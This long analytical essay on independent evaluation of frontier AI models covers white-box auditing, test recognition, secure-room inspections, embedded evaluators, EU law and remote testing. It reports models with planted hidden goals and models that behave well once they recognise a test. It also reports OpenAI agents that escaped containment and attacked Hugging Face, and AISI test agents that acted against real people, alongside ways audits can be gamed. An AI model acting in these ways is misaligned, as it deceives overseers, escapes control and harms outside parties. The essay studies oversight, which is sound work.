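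In one of the models, a white-box tool helped the auditor find a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can often recognise. It picked up features related to regulation, and the auditor's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools. Another hidden behaviour was giving only praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. No white-box tool helped to find this one. The auditor found it by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, in which the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked there.

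A small model from 2025 did the auditing, which weakens the comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often ignored useful tools, or saw a relevant clue and didn't follow it up. An expert or a stronger model might gain more from white-box access than this model did.

### How much internal access adds to a good conversation

Evaluators might credit a white-box tool with a discovery that they could have made by asking the model better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Each decision came with ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. In one scenario, a rule might make the model break a safety policy if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

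A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, and another third learned to give a confident but false explanation. The rest learned only to make decisions. An auditing program received ten decisions by each model and had to predict the model's other decisions. Depending on the run, it also received the model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool.

When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools made the predictions 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate. Several other tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues think many of these tools mostly detected which facts were in the input, and were much less able to detect which ones affected the decision.

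They also derive a limit on how much a white-box tool could possibly help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from earlier decisions and explanations. If a tool adds 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain can't exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. The value of white-box access therefore depends partly on how much the model reveals in conversation, and an evaluator often can't tell in advance whether the model's explanations are true.

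The benefit of access to the weights can also depend on the fault the evaluator is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an automated auditor on medical models with planted biases. All three white-box methods helped it identify a racial bias, but one of them, steering, made it worse at identifying a bias about age.

These studies don't support the claim that finding a hidden goal requires examining the weights, but they also don't show that black-box methods are enough. Researchers planted all of these behaviours through extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues note can leave clear traces inside a model. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find by examining the model's internals, and perhaps by black-box methods too.

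### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators have a more direct reason to examine a model's internals when it might be behaving well because it has noticed the test. Some models write in their reasoning that they have noticed, but others may not. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how they would behave unobserved.

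Anthropic has used internal measurements to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In one test, it told Claude Opus 4.6 that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut the model down. The model declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that when Anthropic translated the model's internal activity into words, the translations included "safety evaluation context" and a remark that the scenario felt constructed. In 10 of 16 evaluations, recognition measured this way exceeded 5 per cent.

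Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, allows a comparison between what the model wrote and what the internal measurements picked up. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on its system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model), gives these figures for single turns in a behavioural audit:

| What Anthropic found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of recognition | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
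| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written signs only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Someone reading the text would have noticed the model recognising the test in 1.1 per cent of turns, while the internal measurement found recognition in 6.8 per cent, a considerable gain from access to internal activity. But the measurement clearly detected recognition in only about a quarter of the turns where the model had written about the test (0.3 per cent of all turns). Since it missed most of the cases that are plain to a reader, it probably missed some of the silent ones too. About 29 per cent of whole conversations showed internal signs of recognition.

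Finding signs that a model recognised a test doesn't show that this changed its behaviour. To check, the evaluator has to suppress the recognition and repeat the test. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes repeating behavioural audits while inhibiting the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and Anthropic used a similar technique on Mythos Preview. If a model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test, although the intervention could also have disrupted something else. An evaluator can't do this with prompts alone, so the premise holds here, at least in the sense that somebody has to be able to change the model's internal activity on the developer's machines.

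### Finding the cause of an incident

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. The customer might have given it an ambiguous instruction, an engineer might have given it too much access, or its training might have rewarded finishing quickly above all else. Investigators would look for the first two causes in transcripts and system settings, and for the third in training records. They would also want to ask the staff who set up the agent what they intended.

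After an incident, inspecting the weights is unlikely to be the best first step, because a model's weights normally stay the same while it works and so contain no record of what happened. The exact version of the model is still useful, because investigators can run it again in the same situation with one thing changed, such as a clearer instruction. The developer must have kept that version and its settings, but investigators only need to be able to run it.

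Casper and colleagues argue that "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, data and similar background, helps auditors trace a fault to the decision that caused it. For example, audits of widely used training sets have found hateful and abusive material. The outside investigation of a 2026 incident at OpenAI also examined what the company's agents had done and why.

### Why full access doesn't produce a certificate

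Examining every weight would not give an evaluator a finding as firm as the IAEA's at an enrichment plant, because the evaluator has no equivalent of the 75 kg that the inspector looks for. Researchers have fully worked out how networks perform some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe doing this for large models as an open problem.

Internal evidence could be stronger than test results. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics. If no program could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model could not tailor its answers to that claim. In practice, though, an auditor can try only some programs. If they all fail, the information might still be there in a form they didn't detect.

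Someone also has to test the tools on models where the answer is known. Taylor and colleagues found that their readings of internal activity were difficult to calibrate, and that false alarms made it hard to trust the correct results. They say the study was too small to estimate error rates for any of their methods. Even a low error rate on faults planted in one model might not carry over to a new model with a fault that nobody planted.

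Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports on 60 cases. Reports based on a model's visible behaviour cited 3.9 pieces of evidence on average, compared with 10.1 for those based on internal evidence. When the researchers shuffled the internal evidence as a control, the reports still cited 9.7 pieces, so a reader couldn't judge from the number of citations whether the internal evidence was relevant. Reviewers did rate the reports with genuine internal evidence as highly accurate.

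### The levels of assurance

Auditors therefore need a way to say how much confidence a finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which take account of the company as well as the model. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Access to the model | Time and cost | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Prompts to several versions, reasoning traces, token probabilities, filters on or off | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
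| 2, moderate | Some internal access, with all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Full white-box access to all models, training data and detailed computing records | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
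| 4, very high | All of this, plus the means to check hardware and records for tampering | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

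In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors get white-box access to every model only at the third level, and even that wouldn't give a very sceptical outsider enough assurance in a high-stakes case. A company could show auditors all the weights it had declared and keep another model elsewhere, much as a host country could keep undeclared uranium. The fourth level is meant to provide evidence strong enough for a treaty between hostile states, so it adds surprise visits, several independent teams and hardware checks.

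The lower levels also require more access than a customer account provides. At the first level, an auditor can turn off filters and compare versions of the model. At the second, the auditor also checks that the company is really using the model it submitted for testing, interviews staff, and repeats some of the company's tests. Much of the added confidence comes from relying less on the company's word, and some of it requires no further access to the weights.

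Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to do the work. They combine these into three access levels and match the levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An evaluator with white-box access could still lack the information to know where to look, or the time to look there.

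Time may be the tightest limit at present. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio received four and narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days may be enough to find a dangerous ability that the model shows readily, but retraining the model to look for hidden abilities, or checking whether a white-box tool works on it, could easily take longer.

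## Inspectors working inside the developer's premises

An evaluator who needs to do more than prompt the model and read its answers can work on the developer's own machines, much as nuclear inspectors read centrifuge drawings that stay at the plant. As with managed access, the arrangement has to protect the secret while letting the evaluator reach a credible conclusion.

### A secure-room inspection, step by step

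This procedure combines terms that OpenAI and its evaluators announced in November 2026 with common practice for reading classified documents.

1. The two sides agree on a question, such as whether a model can break into a certain kind of network once someone has trained away its refusals. They list the model versions, tools, documents and computing time that the evaluators will need.
2. The developer vets the evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest.
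3. On arrival, the evaluators hand in their phones, laptops and drives. They work on the developer's computers, where they can run, retrain and measure the model but can't copy the weight file or send anything outside.
4. The developer scans the evaluators' test programs for malicious code before they run them. An employee stays in the room, and the computers log every command.
5. In the evening, the evaluators lock their notes in a safe on the premises. Anyone who wants to take a page away has to show it to a reviewer first.
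6. When the work ends, the developer deletes any retrained versions of the model while the evaluators watch.
7. The developer reads the draft report and asks for the removal of confidential details. The evaluators publish the rest and explain how the removals affected their conclusions.

The rules work well against theft of the weights. A 200-page notebook with 3,000 characters per page holds 600 kilobytes, about three ten-millionths of a 2-terabyte weight file. But a single line in it could describe a better way of training models. Reviewing notes therefore mainly protects know-how, and the reviewer has to judge what such a line would be worth to a rival.

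Vetting also lets the developer keep out its critics. Under the IAEA's model agreement, if a state's repeated objections to inspectors impede inspections, the Board can take up the matter. An AI evaluator usually has no comparable body to appeal to.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out. A developer that owns the machines can see all the test questions and could train its next model on them. A good score would then mean little. Evaluators could write new questions for every visit, but good questions in biology or computer security take experts a long time to write.

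Inspectors also have to establish whether the model in the room is the one that customers use. Britain had the same difficulty when it inspected telephone equipment.

### Britain's Huawei centre

In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. British phone companies were using Huawei's equipment, and officials worried that its software might contain accidental or deliberate security holes. The centre's staff could examine Huawei's source code for flaws, even though it was a trade secret. The staff were employed by Huawei but held high-level British security clearances.

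Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board that reported every year and was chaired by a senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The accountants Ernst & Young also checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

The board's reports became more critical over time. In 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. In 2019 it described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss it in another. British officials didn't think the Chinese state had planted the defects. The board published these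 embarrassing findings in enough detail for an engineer to act on them, without revealing Huawei's secret code.

The centre had much more trouble showing that the source code it inspected matched the software running on phone networks. A program called a compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that the networks run, and Huawei delivered those instructions. To check that they came from the inspected code, the centre had to compile the code itself and compare the result with the installed software. But Huawei's process for building its software was poorly controlled, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same code. A mismatch might therefore mean that Huawei had installed software built from different code, or only that the tools were unreliable. More than eight years after the centre opened, its staff still couldn't show in general that the code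 they had read was the code in use.

In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year, and told them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply. Officials thought the sanctions would make future products too hard to vouch for.

Matching should be easier for AI models in one respect, because weights don't need compiling and a digital fingerprint can identify the file. However, developers often round the weights to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. An evaluator could have the developer do the rounding in the secure room and then fingerprint the result. This would correspond to the step that Huawei's centre couldn't reliably repeat, but it wouldn't show which file the developer's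 servers run.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI later let in two outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

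According to METR (2026), the three worked on OpenAI's premises for six days without payment and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

The original plan was for two days. According to Reuters, the investigators noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit. Had they stopped on schedule, they would have based their conclusions on an incomplete record. The added material was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

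OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said the report noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

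### The September pledges and the October talks

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The evaluation company Apollo Research gives the main reason for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model its own staff use.

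Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

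Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to CNBC (2026), but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A public letter from evaluators, with more than 200 signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of the findings. It also argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture seems not to meet.

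Control of the findings became the main dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in some of its talks by 8 October.

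Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

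Going by these replies, new evaluators at Anthropic are in a very different position from established ones. New firms have the least standing to resist a company's edits, and Faculty was new to this role. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so much depends on how the developer defines "confidential". A person with knowledge of past dealings said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

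The sources told Reuters that the companies feared embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. The negotiators were considering whether to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once. Having a colleague listen could discourage employees from speaking frankly when evaluators interview them.

Evaluators have little leverage in such talks. NPR reports that companies often give them only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, though in August METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR can therefore turn down developers' money, but it still needs their permission to enter their premises.

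### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

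OpenAI disputed their account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising the contracts.

The public statements don't reveal what information was shared, so an outsider can't tell whose account is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a rule about sensitive data while helping an evaluator. Either way, if other employees can't tell in advance which conversations could get them fired, they will probably say less, and evaluators will lose one of the main advantages of being in the building. A written list of what employees may discuss would help, as long as it covered the subjects evaluators need to ask about.

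### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access, depending on the task, to model checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff. Access differs considerably between assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the announced terms |
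|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment still under discussion |
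| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a contract in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies the computers and workspace, and pays for computing but not for the assessors' time. Transluce can run some of its own tests and request more access during the assessment, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI reads the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

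The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation. If the most worrying behaviour appears before release, as Apollo Research argues, the public may learn nothing about it from this assessment. The committee will learn about it, but the committee belongs to the foundation behind the company being assessed.

Apollo Research accepted a different restriction. According to its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can't publish anything it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company keep an awkward fact out of the report if the only evidence is what someone said.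 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

These terms fall well short of what Altman had promised, and Transluce says so about its own access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She objects that employees help outsiders find out what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In thezvi's view, the pilots are still worth having, but none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

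The narrower scope is easier to defend for a pilot than for a permanent arrangement. A company that has never had outsiders working among its researchers might reasonably start with a few people and one training run. But an evaluator who sees only selected runs can't assess the others. An IAEA inspector who could visit only the cascades on the host's list would have the same problem.

### What Anthropic removed

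METR had broader access at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over about 11 weeks starting in mid-August, it received internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

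METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes this conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the missing material was hard to describe without revealing it. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the conclusion follows from it. That check matters because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

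Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He also said the project had begun well before the pledge on embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

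His argument is plausible for passages that describe a training method. It is weaker for passages that only report a measurement, such as how much faster a particular task has become, because a rival can't easily work out a technique from a percentage. Someone would have to see the removed passages to know how many were of each kind.

Anthropic's right to redact did not prevent METR from publishing unwelcome findings. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. A right to redact is therefore not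 necessarily a veto, although only Anthropic and METR know how the drafts changed before publication.

### Rights of access in law

Nearly all of this access depends on the developer's consent, but the European Union's AI Act gives public authorities firmer rights. Under Article 92, which has applied since August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

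A developer that refuses could face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or grant a right to enter a building, but its wording is broad enough that the Commission could reasonably ask for white-box work on the developer's own machines.

Article 78 contains the corresponding duty of confidentiality, which closely resembles the rules for nuclear inspectors. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against intrusion, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They must protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. But they must also protect the effectiveness of inspections and audits, so a company can't treat secrecy as the only consideration. For certain high-risk systems that police and immigration authorities develop themselves, the technical documents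 stay on those authorities' premises. Inspectors with the right security clearance can consult them there or obtain a copy.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to using qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. They also commit to giving some outside researchers access, after release, to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act, but developers can try to comply in other ways, and Meta declined to sign.

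The United States has no comparable federal power. Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and independent evaluation is one of its four measures. The accord is a voluntary one-page document and, as Reuters notes, does not specify how the reviews should work. It gives evaluators no power to demand access to a training run that a company wants to keep private. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

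Illinois has an AI audit law, and in September California's governor signed two bills on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC reports that one bill sets up a framework for these organisations and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills. A registry could help a developer or regulator find a qualified auditor, but registration alone doesn't entitle an auditor to see anything. Two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which also provides for such organisations. The policy group Fathom, which helped draft the act, wants the government to license the auditors, out of concern that they might approve everything if they depended entirely on the companies for work.

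### Three different fears

A developer might impose the same confidentiality rule whether it fears theft of its weights, leaks of know-how through people, or embarrassment, but each fear needs a separate response.

Restrictions on rooms, devices and file transfers help prevent theft, and evaluators have little reason to object to them, since they don't need to remove the weights from the premises. The risk of theft doesn't justify much control over the evaluators' report, because nobody could reconstruct the weights from it. But if the report describes a security flaw that a thief might use, a short delay in publishing it is reasonable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The delay needs a fixed end, or the developer could keep postponing the report until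 its model was obsolete.

Know-how is harder to protect because evaluators remember it when they leave. Developers can reasonably ask them not to disclose training methods, and to wait before working for a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists such "cool off periods" among its protocols. But these periods are hard for a small profession to staff. Suppose five developers each want a team of six all year, assignments last four months, and everyone must then wait six months before starting at another company. Each evaluator is available for only four months in ten, so filling the 30 positions takes 75 people, more than METR's entire staff.

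Protecting know-how can also justify removing passages from a public report, even passages that support an important conclusion. But this is a reason to limit who reads the evidence, and a regulator with a confidentiality duty like Article 78's could read all of it. Until such arrangements are common, another evaluator can at least check whether the removals were reasonable. METR (2026) did a version of this in March, when it reviewed an unredacted report from Anthropic and commented on what the company had left out of the public version.

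Embarrassment is not a legitimate reason for secrecy. The agreement with Apollo Research reflects this by letting OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. A company may still sincerely believe that an embarrassing number is also a trade secret. One test is whether it would have published the number if it had been flattering. McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing. If that analysis includes a figure that METR had to leave out, Anthropic will find it hard to argue that the figure itself was too sensitive to print.

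A ban on removing unfavourable findings doesn't help if evaluators soften their own reports. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and gets free use of their products. An IAEA inspector can report an anomaly knowing that the treaty still obliges the host to let inspectors back in, whereas METR and Redwood had no such right to return to OpenAI.

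## Testing through remote access and sealed hardware

Two designs let evaluators test a model without entering the developer's building, where they could pick up research ideas, and without holding the weights, which they could lose. With remote access, the model runs on the developer's machines and the evaluator sends it work over a network. The other design uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner. The model and the tests go into the enclave, and only an agreed result comes out.

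### What crosses the connection

Remote access ranges from the customer interface to a service that runs the evaluator's own programs on the model's internal activity. The table shows what the evaluator sends and receives in each case. The sizes are for a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 layers, each passing on 16,000 two-byte numbers.

| Access | What the evaluator sends | What comes back | Size of the reply |
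|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Prompts | Text, with some refusals | About 4 bytes per token |
| Helpful-only version | Prompts, including dangerous ones | Text without refusals | About 4 bytes per token |
| Training interface | Training examples, then prompts | Text from the retrained model | About 4 bytes per token |
| Token probabilities | Prompts | A probability for every possible next token | 200 kilobytes per token |
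| Internal activity | Prompts | Every layer's intermediate results | 3.2 megabytes per token |
| Service with limited results | A program | One score | A few bytes per run |

A single answer of ordinary length from a helpful-only model might explain how to grow a virus. Capping the number of answers slows distillation but doesn't remove this hazard, so evaluators who use such models have to guard their transcripts.

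Internal activity reveals much more about the weights. If a calculation multiplies its input by one secret number, and an input of 3 gives an output of 6, the secret number is 2. A step inside a model may multiply each of 16,000 inputs by its own weight and add the results. Someone who could see the inputs and outputs of that step could solve for the weights, apart from rounding errors, with about 16,000 sufficiently different observations, which about 12,000 words of text could supply. Token probabilities allow a more limited calculation of the same kind, which researchers used to recover part of an OpenAI model through its public interface.

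A developer can instead let the evaluator's program read everything inside the model but limit what the program sends back. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits, so a thousand scores carry less than a kilobyte. But whoever writes the program decides what the score means. A dishonest evaluator could use a score to report the model's number of layers, or use about 70 scores to encode 100 letters of technical detail. The developer can read every program before running it, or offer only a list of approved measurements, but both precautions make it harder for the evaluator to investigate unexpected results.

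Software for this kind of service exists for openly released models. NNsight, for example, lets a researcher write an experiment on a model's internal activity and send it to a remote machine that holds the weights. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest using it in tests of closed models, so that an auditor could propose an experiment without learning the whole architecture.

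### How two governments test models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test models before release, under agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. That December, AISI published the results of a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 model.

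The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of the government can take part in the evaluations through a joint task force.

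CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI wrote in September that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the British arrangement has no statutory mandate and depends on developers continuing to take part. If they stop, AISI will have no models on which to use its expertise and tests.

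AISI has also had trouble confining the models it tests. In August it reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker has. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how AISI designs them. By 1 October AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work. Keeping the weights on a guarded server wouldn't have prevented this kind of harm, because the agents could act through any connection the test gave them.

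### What evaluators need to hide

Remote access protects the weights much better than it protects the tests. The developer's computers have to read a prompt to answer it, so they can also store it. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google has long used contracts and "zero-logging" procedures, under which it keeps no record of outside evaluators' prompts. But a remote evaluator cannot confirm that nobody kept a copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* concludes that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's privacy.

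Leaked questions can inflate a model's score on an ordinary test, but on a test of dangerous ability they can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model can answer 400 of 600 questions about making chemical weapons. If the developer has seen half the questions, including 200 of those 400, it could train the model to refuse those 200. The score would fall from 67 to 33 per cent, although the model could still answer similar questions that weren't on the test. A developer could also do this by accident if its safety training data included stored prompts from the test.

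Scale AI has produced a 600-question test for the American centre, covering chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale's Max Fenkell as saying governments need tests that models have never seen. Classified tests are even harder to share. To judge whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs marking notes that may be state secrets. The questions alone could show a developer, or a spy in its offices, which steps the government thinks are difficult.

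OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the usual choice: either the developer sends its model to the evaluator and risks exposing its intellectual property, or the evaluator sends its questions to the developer and risks compromising the test. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, and PySyft is its main product. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet both sides' security requirements.

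### One evaluation in an enclave

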